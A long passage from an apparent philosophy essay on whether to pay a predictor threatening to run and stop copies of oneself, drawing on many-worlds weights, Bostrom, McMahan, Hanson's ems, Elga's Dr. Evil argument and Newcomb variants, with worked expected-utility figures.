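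You face a one in two risk only on a view between these. On that view, you could become the copy, and if you did, the original's survival would be no comfort. This would be true if you were a soul that went to one of the two bodies at random. Parfit considered whether each of us is a separate thing of this kind, over and above our brains and experiences, and rejected the idea for lack of evidence.

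### Quantum coins

Copying looks much more like flipping a coin if the copies survive and the predictor copies them as well. After ten rounds in which everyone goes through the machine, there would be 1,024 people. Of these, 672 would have come out as the original four, five or six times, as you would expect from a fair coin. Only one would have been the original every time. But in ten later-copy threats, the predictor stops each copy before the next round, so the only person left is the one who was the original every time.

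On the *many-worlds interpretation* of quantum theory, both outcomes of a quantum coin flip occur, and the world splits in much this way. *MWI, copies and probability* (Roko 2010) compares a person to a tree whose branches get thinner as they divide. Bundled together, the branches would be as thick as the trunk. The thickness of a branch is its *weight*, which equals the probability that ordinary quantum theory gives to its outcome.

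If the predictor uses a quantum coin, you start in a world of weight 1. After one flip, you are dead in a branch of weight ½ and alive in another of the same weight. After ten flips, you are alive only in branches with a total weight of 1/1,024. Carrying out the later-copy threat doesn't reduce your weight, because the computer that runs the copy is in the same branch as you. The copy never took any weight from the original, so when the predictor stops the copy, the original is still alive with a weight of 1.

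Roko wrote his post in reply to forum users who had told him that they placed little or no value on extra copies of themselves that they would never interact with. He imagined throwing one of them a grenade with a quantum detonator, which would kill the user in half the branches by weight and give him $100 in the other half. Roko asked whether a user who doesn't care about copies should thank him for the money. One commenter, Kaj Sotala, was willing to accept the grenade, but only if many-worlds were certainly true, nobody would miss him, and the grenade never merely maimed him, among other conditions. Another, cousin_it, replied that people would feel the same about a grenade with an ordinary random detonator, which makes no copies. They care about the risk of dying, and that doesn't commit them to caring about a copy elsewhere in the universe.

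Wei Dai, another commenter, saw a conflict between three common beliefs: that we value our copies in other quantum branches, that we don't value copies that are merely somewhere else in space, and that we ought to value both kinds in the same way. The difference in weight is a reason to give up the third belief. Your versions in tomorrow's branches are your only future, so when one dies your future shrinks. A copy in a computer adds to that future. Chris Maloney's mailing-list message *Re: predictions* (1999) quotes a correspondent named Hal on another difference, which is that quantum branching duplicates everything you own but a copying machine doesn't.

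Making and stopping a copy would be equivalent to flipping a quantum coin if you counted the versions of you and ignored their weight, because each produces two versions, one of which soon dies. But by that count, a quantum coin weighted 99% towards heads would also be equivalent to a fair one, and nobody should think the two are equally safe. A critic in the forum discussion *the quantum amplitude argument against ethics deduplication* objected that we can't learn from physics how weight is related to consciousness. The critic is right, so the claim that weight matters is an extra assumption. Still, people who believe in many worlds need some such assumption if they want to use quantum probabilities to guide their choices.

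### What defenders of the equivalence can still say

To answer MugaSofer's question about the odds, suppose you refuse, fall asleep and wake up in a plain room, knowing that the predictor has put a copy of you in an identical one. You may well think there is a 50% chance that you have less than an hour to live, and you would be frightened. That hour of fear is a real drawback of refusing. But the predictor could end the original's fear by telling it the truth, that it had never been in danger. Someone who survives a coin flip could not be told this truthfully, because the coin could have killed them.

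The philosopher David Lewis gave defenders a better way to make sense of uncertainty before the copying. In *Survival and Identity* (1976), he argued that when a person divides, there were already two people, who shared the same body and thoughts until the division, just as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Simon Saunders and David Wallace used this idea in *Branching and Uncertainty* (2008) to explain how someone in a many-worlds universe could be uncertain about the future. On this account, if you are going to refuse, two people are sitting in your chair, and each can wonder whether they are the one the predictor will stop.

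Refusing doesn't put a long life at risk. If you pay, only one person was ever in the chair, and that person lives. If you refuse, that person still lives, and a second person who shares your past gets an extra hour. A coin flip can take away decades that someone would otherwise have had.

Defenders also have to explain why adding copies can't make a real danger go away. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009) raises this problem with a lottery. If you should expect to be any of your continuers with equal probability, you could make yourself expect to win by arranging to wake up as a trillion copies whenever you won. Similarly, you could respond to the coin threat by asking a friend to make 99 copies of you if the coin lands tails. Only one of your 101 possible continuers would die, so your risk would seem to fall from 50% to about 1%, even though the coin would still kill half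 of the people who tried this.

The average view avoids this mistake if you average separately within each outcome. Heads is then worth 0 however many copies your friend had planned to make, tails is worth 4.605, and the coin threat is as bad as before. But this separates the averages from the probabilities, so you can no longer say that the copy gives you a one in two chance of dying, only that you care about the average.

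Some people seem to care in roughly this way, at least before the copying. They want their future selves to do well on average, and they expect each one to look after its own interests afterwards. Someone like this would pay $90,000 to prevent the copy from being made. But if the predictor had already made the copy and offered to let it live for $1,000, they would keep their money if they knew they were the original.

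## Is anything lost when a short-lived copy is stopped?

Refusing the later-copy threat puts you in no danger, but you might still pay for the copy's sake. People sometimes give up money to protect strangers, and the copy has all your memories. But this is a reason to pay only if paying spares the copy some harm. The predictor hasn't threatened to hurt the copy, and if you refuse, the copy gets an hour of life it wouldn't otherwise have had.

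### If the copy's hour is the same as yours

Suppose the predictor simulates the room you are sitting in so that the copy sees, hears and feels exactly what you do. For an hour you both think the same thoughts at the same moments, and then the predictor stops the copy. George Levy raised this kind of case on a mailing list in 2001, asking whether someone who makes N copies, keeps them identical and then kills them has killed N people.

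In *Quantity of experience* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the two possible views of such cases. Under *Duplication*, two brains in exactly the same state have two separate streams of experience, even though nobody could tell them apart from the inside. Under *Unification*, both brains produce a single experience. If Unification is true, the predictor's computer adds no experience, and stopping it takes none away because the same experience continues in your head, so you should pay nothing.

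Bostrom argued for Duplication, partly because of what Unification implies about pain. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would create no more pain, so nobody who cared only about pain could object to it. Torturing someone would also be harmless if an exact match of their brain state already existed somewhere else. The universe may well be infinite, in which case random processes would almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Every possible experience would then exist whatever we did, so nobody could cause or prevent any pain.

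Unification would also make it hard to learn from observation. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang as about 2.7 kelvin. In a big enough universe, a few observers with faulty instruments would get 3.1 instead. We can trust our reading because correct readings are far more common than false ones. But under Unification, each possible experience exists only once, however many brains have it. Correct readings would then be no more common than false ones, so a reading of 2.7 would not be evidence of the true temperature.

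Bostrom found only one defender of Unification, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving identical signals. A surgeon swaps a small part of one for the matching part of the other, and repeats this until all the matter in each brain has moved to the other end. You never seem to move, yet you finish at the other end, so Zuboff concluded that you were at both ends all along. Bostrom answered that this is a puzzle about which person you are, and that the number of experiences never changes because there are always two brains on the table, each with its own experience.

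It is hard to say how many copies there are. The forum post *the ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* describes an argument it credits to Mihnea Maftei. Falling dominoes can in principle carry out any computation, so if a computer can be conscious, an array of dominoes can be too. If you cut every domino in half, the left halves and the right halves each carry out the whole computation. It seems absurd that the cut created a second mind, or that someone working through the program by hand could create more experience by using a thicker pencil. The conclusion, which the post calls the Ignore-Copies view, is that the number of physical copies of an experience isn't well defined and so cannot matter.

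Bostrom answered this for a similar case, in which someone splits a computer's copper wires lengthwise. Imagining a plane down the middle of each wire changes nothing, and neither does moving the halves apart once there is insulation between them. So the second mind must appear when the insulation goes in, because from then on each half could compute something different if it received different inputs. By the same test, the halved dominoes are two computers. Bostrom concluded that if the insulation leaks, there can even be a fractional number of experiences.

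This answer has a strange consequence. A predictor could double the number of people it was about to stop by sliding plastic film through its wires to split each circuit into two identical ones, and nobody in the simulation would notice. Still, this is easier to believe than the claim that torture is harmless whenever an exact copy of it is happening elsewhere.

### One hundred simulations

You can accept that the copy has its own experience and still doubt that the experience is worth anything, since you are having the same one. Wei Dai's *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* describes a case that illustrates this doubt. Omega tells you that everyone you know lives in a simulation, and that 100 computers are each running the same simulation in sync. The organization that maintains the computers is almost out of money. It can switch off 99 of them and keep one, or take a gamble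 with a 1% chance of saving all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all.

On average, one simulation survives either way, so on the total view of copies you should be indifferent. Wei Dai preferred to keep one for certain, and guessed that most people would too. He called the underlying intuition "identical copy immortality": extra identical copies add little, and little is lost when some are destroyed, as long as one survives.

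A commenter suggested that people dislike risk. Another replied that this makes sense for money, but that if you avoid risks with simulations, you must already think the hundredth is worth less than the first. A third commenter imagined another 50 copies on someone else's computers, with their future assured. The commenter could then be indifferent between Wei Dai's two options, but still thought both were better than switching off all 100 and spending the money on a good time. If extra copies were worth almost nothing, switching off all 100 should have been nearly as good as the other options.

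*Replication Ethics*, by the physicist Adrian Kent (2017), compares running one person's life many times with running the lives of many different people. Kent called the view that a repeated life adds nothing *replication futility*, and the view that it adds less than a new person's life *replication inferiority*. You can hold either view without accepting Unification. Kent found it hard not to feel that a universe with a billion identical Alices is less good than one with a billion different people. If each identical life counted in full, the best use of spare computers might be to find the happy life that needs the least computing power and run it on all of them.

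These examples are persuasive because they involve good lives, and we like good things to be varied. The intuition is much weaker for bad lives. If a billion identical Alices were in agony, few people would think it pointless to rescue all but one. One commenter on Wei Dai's post accepted something close to this, arguing that synchronized copies under torture are one individual in two places. But a preference for variety can explain why we'd rather create a new person than a second Alice without implying that the second Alice's pain doesn't count.

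Aaronson has suggested judging such cases by how much information we would lose. On this view, destroying a mind is wrong because it destroys knowledge and perspectives that nobody can replace. Deleting the last copy of an emulated brain should count as murder, but if there are other copies, deleting one is at worst like damaging property. A copy whose mental states always match yours knows nothing that you don't, so stopping it would destroy no information. Aaronson saw it as an advantage that we could apply this rule without settling whether emulated brains are conscious. Ignoring consciousness is a weakness here, though, because we are assuming that the copy is conscious, and a person has a claim not to be killed even if they have nothing new to tell the world.

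Ignoring copies also creates a problem for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum theory. Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll tried to explain quantum probabilities by considering an experimenter, Alice, just after a measurement but before she learns the result. There are then two Alices in the same conscious state, one in each branch. Sebens and Carroll argued that each should be unsure which branch she is in, and that only the usual quantum probabilities fit her uncertainty. But if it makes no sense to ask how many Alices there are, neither can sensibly wonder which one she is, and the explanation fails.

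A reader of *the ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* pointed out that if many-worlds is true, someone who gives no weight to extra copies would have to conclude that nothing we do matters, even if space is finite. Suppose you fill a computer's memory with random bits from a quantum source and run the result as a program. Every program that fits in the memory then runs in some branch, including the conscious ones. The post's author, who had thought that many-worlds didn't have this implication, conceded the point.

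You could try to avoid this conclusion by adding up the weights of all the branches in which an experience occurs at least once. Torturing someone in every branch would then be worse than torturing them in a few low-weight ones, while a second copy in the same branch would still add nothing. But Sebens and Carroll's explanation would fail anyway, and this approach wouldn't help if every branch contained an infinite universe.

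In practice, your hour and the copy's would almost never match exactly. Kent argued that tiny differences, such as a pixel that is briefly the wrong shade, shouldn't change a life's value much. So if an identical copy adds nothing, a nearly identical one adds very little. If you compare whole lifetimes, a copy that spends its hour in a different room is nearly identical to you. But the copy only remembers the decades you lived before the copying, so it adds only its hour, which may be nothing like yours.

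### Death or a forgotten hour

Many people might not think of stopping an hour-old copy as a death if copying were routine. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes a future economy run by brain emulations, or ems, which make copies of themselves, called *spurs*, for short jobs. Spurs begin at the start of a workday and end or retire when it is over, and many of their tasks take about one subjective hour. Using them cuts costs by a factor of two or three. Hanson expects ems to regard the end of a spur as "a part of them they choose not to remember".

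Parfit made a similar comparison with his sleeping pill. Few people would say that somebody dies when a drug makes them forget an hour, since a person remains with all their memories from before that hour. Likewise, when the predictor stops the copy, you still have all the memories it had when the simulation began.

If this is all that happens, the harm is tiny. Suppose you expect to live another 40 years and that the 4.605 your life is worth on the benchmark curve is spread evenly over them. An hour is then worth about $1.31 to you. Forgetting a pleasant hour should be less bad for you than missing it altogether, so you shouldn't pay even $1.31 to prevent the copy's hour from being forgotten.

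But the person who had the hour is still alive after the drug erases their memory of it, and they can go on to have more hours. When the predictor stops the copy, nothing passes from the computer into your head. If each stream of consciousness has its own interest in going on, the copy loses decades of life, not just the memory of an hour.

Hanson's ems might not be good guides to this question either. He is predicting their attitudes, and in a competitive economy the workers who didn't mind ending would get more of the jobs, whether or not they were right not to mind. A spur can also remember agreeing to the job. The predictor's copy remembers refusing to pay, but only at a time when it knew it was the original and had nothing to fear for itself.

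If the writer Holden Karnofsky is right in *What counts as death?*, even the drug and the predictor differ very little. He thinks a new person replaces each of us every moment and remembers being the last one. He cares about his future selves much as he cares about friends, because they share his personality and will continue his relationships and projects. If someone vaporized him and created a copy elsewhere, he would think of it as teleporting. In the later-copy threat, your relationships and projects continue with you, and only what the copy began during its hour ends.

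Karnofsky adds that someone could share his view and still care a lot about whether their future selves get to exist. This person would regret the decades that the copy misses. But on Karnofsky's view, those decades would have belonged to other people, who will now never exist. Stopping the copy would then be no worse than not making it, and anyone who regretted those people's absence would also have to regret every copy that nobody makes.

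Philosophers also disagree about what kind of thing dies when one of us does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) sets out three main views:

- According to *animalism*, we are human animals. A simulation isn't an animal, so no animal dies when the predictor stops it.
- According to *mindism*, we are minds. The copy's mind ends with the program, just as yours would end if your brain stopped working for good.
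- According to *personism*, we are creatures capable of self-awareness. Personists usually add that we survive as long as the right psychological connections do, and nearly all of the copy's memories and character survive in you.

On any of these views, it matters whether the stop is permanent. A frozen embryo isn't dead, because warming it can restart its activity, and much the same would be true of a paused copy as long as the predictor kept the data. Hanson estimates that ems could afford to save a backup at least every five minutes of experience, so an em that ended suddenly would lose very little, but the predictor in this case saves nothing.

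### What the copy loses

Suppose the copy is a person with its own interest in living. The ancient philosopher Epicurus argued that death doesn't harm even ordinary people, because once they are dead, there is nobody left to harm. The usual reply, which Thomas Nagel made famous, is that death harms people by depriving them of the good things they would otherwise have had. On this *deprivation account*, a copy that could have had a life as good as yours loses 4.605 when it is stopped.

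You can't give the copy a longer life. It lives for an hour if you refuse to pay and never exists if you pay. Stopping the copy deprives it compared with letting it continue, but not compared with never making it.

In *Eating animals the nice way*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (2008) examined the same problem for a farmer who gives animals contented lives, kills them painlessly and replaces them with others. Defenders of this practice sometimes say it is better for the animals, since they would not otherwise have existed. McMahan answered that "better for" compares two ways things could go for someone, and if an animal never exists, there is nobody for whom things could have gone worse. An animal's life can still be good for it, and being killed can still be bad for it. Likewise, the copy's hour may be good for it and its end very bad for it, but it would not have been better off if you had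 paid, because it would never have existed.

The years someone stands to lose are a reason to keep them alive once they exist, but not a reason to prevent them from existing. So the copy's loss of 4.605 shouldn't be subtracted from the value of its hour to decide whether it should be created. The hour is worth almost nothing, so the subtraction would imply that refusing creates someone whose life has a large negative value. The same arithmetic would condemn many ordinary lives. Someone who lives happily to 30, but could have lived to 80, has had 30 good years and lost 50, and subtracting one from the other would imply that their parents should never have had them.

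McMahan's account of interests gives a similar result. On his account, the strength of an individual's interest in living, often called a *time-relative interest*, depends on how much good lies ahead of it and how closely its mind now is connected to its mind later. McMahan thinks killing most animals matters less than killing people, partly because animals make few plans and barely think about the future. An hour-old copy has all your plans and expects to carry them out, so its interest in living is about as strong as yours, even though it is as young as a newborn animal.

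The copy's interest in living begins only when the copy starts running. McMahan argues that nobody has an interest in coming into existence, and that once someone exists, killing them is no less wrong because the killer created them. Otherwise, parents could justify killing their children by saying they were only taking back what they gave. So the copy's interest gives you a strong reason to save it if the predictor offers to keep it running after it has started, but not before you answer the threat, because the copy doesn't exist yet.

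In *The moral significance of animal pain and animal death*, Elizabeth Harman (2011) rejects both McMahan's time-relative account and the common idea that we have strong reasons not to hurt animals but no strong reasons against killing them painlessly in their prime. The dispute makes little difference for the copy, because McMahan already thinks that killing a person is seriously wrong. He imagines a society that strictly limits births but lets some extra people be born on the condition that doctors kill them painlessly at 50 and use their organs. These people have lives well worth living and wouldn't exist without the scheme. McMahan still thinks the scheme is clearly wrong, because people have a right not to be killed.

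By that standard, the predictor wrongs the copy by stopping it, even if its hour was pleasant. The predictor might try to avoid wronging it by writing a program that ends on its own after an hour. McMahan considered a similar case, in which animals are genetically engineered to die when the farmer would otherwise have killed them. He thought this was as objectionable as killing them, but found it hard to explain why, since nobody kills the animals.

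It doesn't follow that refusing to pay is wrong. Suppose a couple learn that if they have a child, someone will murder the child at age 50. If they have the child anyway, most of us would blame the murderer rather than the parents. The copy's case is more troubling, because the copy lives for only an hour and remembers a life that it expects to continue. But paying would protect the copy's right to life only by preventing the copy from ever existing.

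### If you give the copy 1% of your own weight

Some people will still feel that they should prevent the copy's end, even if the only way to do so is to prevent its beginning. How much they should pay depends on how much they care about the copy. Let k be the weight you give the copy's interests compared with your own, and suppose that stopping it is a harm as large as losing your whole life. The most you should pay is the amount c for which

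u(W − c) = u(W) − k × 4.605

If you give the copy 1% of the weight you give yourself, the harm counts for 0.046 and you should pay up to about $4,500. It was worth paying the same amount to escape a 1 in 100 risk of your own death, because the calculation is identical.

| Weight you give the copy | Most you should pay |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | $459 |
| 1% | $4,501 |
| 10% | $36,904 |
| 100% | $99,000 |

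You should pay the $1,000 if you give the copy more than about 0.22% of the moral weight you give yourself. Many people would give that much weight to someone who shares their memories, or even to a stranger they had met. The right weight isn't obvious. A commenter on *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* proposed that everyone should receive one unit of moral weight at birth and share it with any copies, because otherwise people could multiply their importance by copying themselves. If you and the copy split that unit equally, you would have to give it the same weight as yourself and pay up to $99,000.

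How much you care about the copy matters only if you count stopping it as a reason not to make it. If McMahan is right about interests, you can care about the copy as much as you care about yourself and still have no reason to pay to prevent it from having a pleasant hour.

### If the hour is frightening or painful

Most people think we have a strong reason not to create someone who will be miserable, but no comparable reason to create someone who will be happy. Philosophers call this the *procreation asymmetry*. McMahan found both halves entirely compelling but knew of no satisfactory explanation for the difference. If the asymmetry holds, you have a reason to pay if the copy's hour would be miserable, but a pleasant hour gives you no reason to pay or to refuse.

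The copy is quite likely to be frightened, and a truthful predictor can reassure only the original. An hour of fear would be a small part of your life, and you would probably forget most of it, but that hour is the copy's entire life. The good years it remembers are years you lived, so they can't make up for the fear.

Even so, preventing ordinary fear isn't worth much money. If the hour is as bad for the copy as an average hour of your life is good for you, and you give the copy's feelings the same weight as your own, you should pay $1.31 to prevent it, or about $131 if it is 100 times as bad. Preventing it would be worth $1,000 only if it were about 765 times as bad, which is bad enough that you would give up a month of your life to avoid it. If you give the copy's feelings only 1% of the weight you give your own, you would have to be willing to give up almost nine years to avoid such an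 hour before preventing it was worth $1,000.

An hour of waiting nervously in a quiet room is not nearly bad enough to justify losing a month to prevent it, but an hour of torture could easily be. If the predictor plans to torture the copy before stopping it, you have a good reason to pay even if you don't care about the decades the copy will miss.

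## Could you already be the copy while you are deciding?

In the predictive-copy threat, the predictor has learned what you will say by putting a copy of you through this same conversation. The copy couldn't tell that it was a copy, and you can't tell whether you are one. If you are the copy, the original hasn't heard the threat yet, and your life depends on what the predictor does after you answer. If the predictor instead planned to torture a copy made later, you would know that the victim would be somebody else.

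How frightened you should be depends on how likely it is that you are the copy. The best-known argument about this comes from the Dr. Evil puzzle in Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004).

### Dr. Evil's letter

Dr. Evil is safe in a battlestation on the moon and plans to destroy the Earth. He receives a letter from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends false or misleading messages. The Force writes that it has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put Dup in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so both of them are reading the letter now. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

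Before the letter came, Dr. Evil might have said that he didn't care what happened to any duplicates, even if they believed they were Dr. Evil. Elga thinks he can't reason this way once he has read the letter. He now knows that two people are in exactly his state of mind, and that one of them remembers somebody else's childhood. His memories can't show which of the two he is. He should think he is just as likely to be Dup as Dr. Evil, and he should surrender, because his plans aren't worth the risk of torture.

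Elga compares this to not knowing what time it is. O'Leary is spending the night in the trunk of his car. He knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first awakening. When he wakes at 1:00, he can't tell that it is 1:00, because he wouldn't remember an earlier awakening at 2:00 either. In the predictive-copy threat, if you don't know whether you are the copy or the original, you also don't know what time it is, because the copy has the conversation first.

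Elga's general rule is that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence". Credence is degree of belief, and a centered world is a complete description of a world with one person at one time marked in it. Two centered worlds are similar if they describe the same world and the people marked in them can't tell their situations apart.

The rule applies only if you think your world contains someone whose experiences are just like yours. It doesn't imply that you are as likely as not to be a brain in a vat, because a world in which you are one is a different world from the one you believe in. Elga borrows an example from the philosopher Hartry Field in which the rule could apply. A maintenance man is dusting brains in vats when he notices that the program feeding them their experiences is labeled "maintenance man dusting brains in vats", which gives him good reason to worry that he is one of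 the brains.

### Why exactly one half?

Elga argues that Dr. Evil should be unsure whether he is the copy, and that his credence should be exactly one half. The argument for one half is about a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers make a duplicate of him and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. Both men then wake, and neither can tell which one he is. The coin has nothing to do with the copying, so each should give heads a credence of 10%, and would still do so if he found out who he was.

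Now suppose the researchers let only one of them wake. If the coin lands heads, Al wakes and the duplicate stays in a coma. If it lands tails, the reverse happens. Elga claims that whoever wakes should still assign heads a probability of 10%. Al knew the night before that someone would wake up feeling like this however the coin landed, so waking up gives him no evidence about how it landed.

Let a be Al's credence that he is Al when both men wake. His credence that he is Al and the coin landed heads is 0.1a, and his credence that he is the duplicate and it landed tails is 0.9(1 − a). Someone who wakes alone knows that one of these is true, so his credence in heads should be

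0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a))

This is 10% only if a is one half.

Elga rejects the objection that whoever wakes alone should trust his memory of being Al and conclude that the coin landed heads. If he reasoned this way, Al could know in advance that the person who woke would feel sure he was Al, however the coin landed, even though that person would be the duplicate nine times out of ten.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that Elga's reasoning is circular. Someone who wakes alone has lost the information that he is Al, and he has learned that his identity depends on the coin. Whether this should change his credence in heads depends on how likely he thought he was to be Al before considering that link. If he thought it was 90% likely, his credence in heads becomes 50%, which is consistent. It stays at 10% only if he thought he was equally likely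 to be either man. Azhar and colleagues still find equal credences reasonable, since Al has no reason to favour either possibility, and they agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys being evil.

Sebens and Carroll support equal credences in a different way in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2014). They propose the principle that your credence about which of several identical observers you are shouldn't depend on what happens elsewhere in the universe. A strengthened version of this principle gives Dr. Evil even odds of being the copy.

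Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that rules like Elga's confuse risk with uncertainty. A coin toss is a risk, because you know the odds. According to Weatherson, Al has no odds for who he is, and when he wakes alone, the coin becomes as uncertain as his identity. He might do better to have a range of credences than a single number.

### If no credence is correct

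Adlam (2024) goes further in *Against Self-Location*, arguing that no consistent set of credences about which duplicate you are is more rational than any other. If you wake without an alarm and wonder what time it is, some process in your body determined when you woke, and your credences can be better or worse guesses about that process. But no process assigned you to be Dr. Evil or Dup. Both men exist, and once you have described them both, no physical facts are left to guess.

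This also weakens the argument that you should divide your credence equally because you have no reason to favour either side. Giving each face of a die the same credence usually works because a throw is as likely to land on one face as another, and we stop doing it when we learn that the die is loaded. With duplicates, there is no such process for equal credences to match. Adlam also rejects the step from the case in which one man wakes to the case in which both do. A man who wakes alone is wondering how a coin landed, which is an ordinary question about the world, and answering it needn't settle how he should divide his credence between two people who both exist.

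Betting can't show which credences are best. In Adlam's example, five copies spend a year in comas. They receive the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 at random, and each is fed in proportion to its number. On waking, before they can notice how heavy they are, each bets on its number. If they want as many copies as possible to win, they should all bet on 1. If they care about each copy in proportion to its weight, they should all bet on 10. No experiment could show that either bet is wrong, because what they should bet follows directly from whom they care about. Adlam concludes that these credences work as a "caring measure", a record of how much you care about each of the people you could be.

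If Adlam is right, Dr. Evil can refuse to surrender without making any mistake in reasoning, but only if he gives little or no weight to the pain of someone who may be the one deciding. People who fear torture usually fear it whether or not they are copies. Someone who wants to survive has no obvious reason to give the copy less than half the weight, and the calculations below give the same results whether that half is a credence or a measure of concern.

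### What it is worth paying

Suppose you care only about your own future, whoever you are. If you refuse or pay an amount c, your life is then worth:

| | You refuse | You pay c |
|---|---|---|
| You are the original | u(W) | u(W − c) |
| You are the copy, and the predictor stops it whatever it says | 0 | 0 |
| You are the copy, and the predictor stops it only if it refuses | 0 | u(W − c) |

In the unconditional form of the threat, refusing is worth u(W)/2 and paying is worth u(W − c)/2. You should therefore refuse to pay even $1. You are in as much danger as someone facing the coin, but paying does not reduce it.

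Adlam's discussion of Boltzmann brains supports the same answer. These are brains with false memories that random fluctuations might form in a vast universe, and most would last only a moment. Adlam thinks you could reasonably ignore them when you bet, since they wouldn't live to enjoy their winnings. Similarly, the copy in the unconditional threat won't live to benefit from paying.

In the conditional form, a copy that pays goes on living. Refusing is still worth u(W)/2, but paying is worth u(W − c) whether or not you are the copy. These are the same values as in the coin threat, so the most you should pay is again $90,000. CDT and EDT agree because what happens to you depends only on your own answer, and the predictor has made exactly one copy whatever you decide. Both theories are harder to apply when refusing creates the copy.

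The $90,000 figure doesn't depend much on the argument about credences. If s is your credence that you are the copy, you should be willing to pay as much as you would to avoid a probability s of dying. Given Weatherson's objection, you might say only that s is between 10% and 90%. The most you should pay is then between $36,904 and $98,415, and the predictor is asking for only $1,000.

The predictor might not need to simulate you every time. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a predictor in Newcomb's problem that flips a fair coin, simulates you on tails and guesses at random on heads. If the predictor making the threat did this, there would be one of you on heads and two on tails. Your credence in being the copy would be 1/4 if you thought hearing the threat was no evidence about the coin, and 1/3 if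 you thought it was evidence for tails, since there are more of you to hear it on tails. The most you should pay would be $68,377 in the first case and $78,456 in the second.

The same dispute arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, without remembering any earlier awakening. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) favours the reasoning that gives heads a probability of 1/3, but notes that Elga's principle of indifference doesn't establish this by itself, because heads and tails are different worlds.

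Cooper and colleagues also suggest that you should perhaps identify with a prediction that behaves exactly as you do, even if the predictor doesn't simulate you. That might help with Newcomb's problem, but it wouldn't make this threat frightening, because you have no life to lose if you are a calculation without experiences.

### If the copy's life is worse

The $90,000 figure also depends on the copy living as well after paying as the original would with the same money. A simulated life might be shorter or duller. If v is the value of the copy's remaining life as a fraction of the original's, the most you should pay is the amount c for which (1 + v) × u(W − c) = u(W).

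| Value of the copy's life compared with the original's | Most you should pay |
|---|---|
| 100% | $90,000 |
| 50% | $78,456 |
| 10% | $34,207 |
| 0 | $0 |

Paying $1,000 is worthwhile if v is more than about 0.22%. If you spread the value of your life evenly over 40 years, as before, 0.22% of it is about 32 days. So even a promise to keep a paying copy running for two months would justify paying.

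Another assumption is that the original suffers nothing for refusing except an uneasy conscience. If the predictor also killed an original who refused, refusing would be worth 0 whether you were the original or the copy, so you should pay up to $99,000.

Elga's argument implies that Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling the battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats that shared his experiences, each of which would be tortured if it surrendered. He would then probably be one of those brains, so he shouldn't surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of duplicates of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga disliked the idea that the fate of the Earth could depend on such a "brain race", and *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* also calls it somewhat unsettling that the principle favours situations with many duplicates.

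You could try the same defence. Suppose a friend had agreed to run a copy of you that would hear the same demand, and to stop it if it paid. Paying would then be dangerous too, because your friend would be threatening to kill someone who might be you. There would be three of you, and one would die whether you all paid or all refused, so you should pay nothing. If the predictor then ran a second copy of its own, refusing would kill two of the four and paying would kill one, so you should pay up to $78,456.

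### Can you save yourself by not choosing?

Maxwell, the hero of Yitz's story, walks away from both boxes because the program that ran his copy ended as soon as the copy chose.

If the simulation continues after he leaves, leaving can be the right decision even though he probably gives up a million dollars. Suppose he has $100,000 and the benchmark curve. Leaving is worth 4.605 whether he is the original or the copy. If he takes only the black box, he ends up with $1,100,000 if he is the original and dies if he is the copy, which is worth 7.003/2, or about 3.50. The box would have to contain at least $9.9 million to be worth the risk.

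But Dagon suggested in the comments that the god might end the simulation when Maxwell leaves. In that case, leaving is worth only 2.303 and Maxwell should take the black box. Dagon added that Yitz couldn't assume the rules were complete just because Maxwell had heard no others. Another reader wrote an ending in which the god rewards Maxwell with two million dollars for refusing both boxes, and a third added that the simulation ended as soon as he accepted the money.

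A commenter called Shmi thought Maxwell had nothing to fear. Shmi followed Aaronson's view that identical copies add no information to the world, and so counted them all as one. Neither the original nor the copy would notice anything when the program ended, so leaving would only cost the original a million dollars. But not noticing your death doesn't make it harmless. The coin threat would be just as bad if the predictor killed you in your sleep.

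lsusr (2023), in *Newcomb Variant*, describes a case in which the danger comes from opening a second box. You keep the contents of any box you open. Omega has predicted whether you would open the second box after finding $100 in the first. If it predicted that you would, it left both boxes empty, and if not, it put $100 in each. You open the first box and find $100.

Omega's predictions are always right, so if you find $100 in the first box and then open the second, you must be in a simulation that Omega is running to make its prediction. Opening the second box will end the simulation and kill you, so lsusr advises you to leave it closed.

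One commenter, Ben, objected that the simulation will end anyway. Once Omega knows that you are leaving the box closed, it has what it needs, and you don't get to live a full and happy life. Ben would still leave the box closed, but for the sake of the real Ben, who gets $100 because the simulated Ben left it closed. Another commenter, Elias, pointed out that opening the box doesn't put you into a simulation, because you are either already in one or not. Leaving the box closed only keeps you from finding out.

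Both objections seem right unless Omega lets the simulation continue when the box stays closed. The case doesn't specify that it does, and Maxwell's god doesn't say so either. In the conditional predictive-copy threat, the predictor removes this doubt by promising that a copy that pays will live.

Replying to lsusr, Vladimir_Nesov questioned whether Omega would need to simulate you at all, since you can often prove what a program will do without running it. This doesn't help against a predictor who has told you that it did run a copy.

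### Should the copy care about the original?

Ben was willing to die if that left the real Ben better off. A similar concern is central to Neal's *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), which returns to the idea in his 2006 paper that you might be the predictor's simulation. He now argues that you should take both boxes if the predictor works by sorting people into categories, say by their education or personality. But he still thinks a predictor that is right 99.99% of the time would have to simulate your thoughts in detail.

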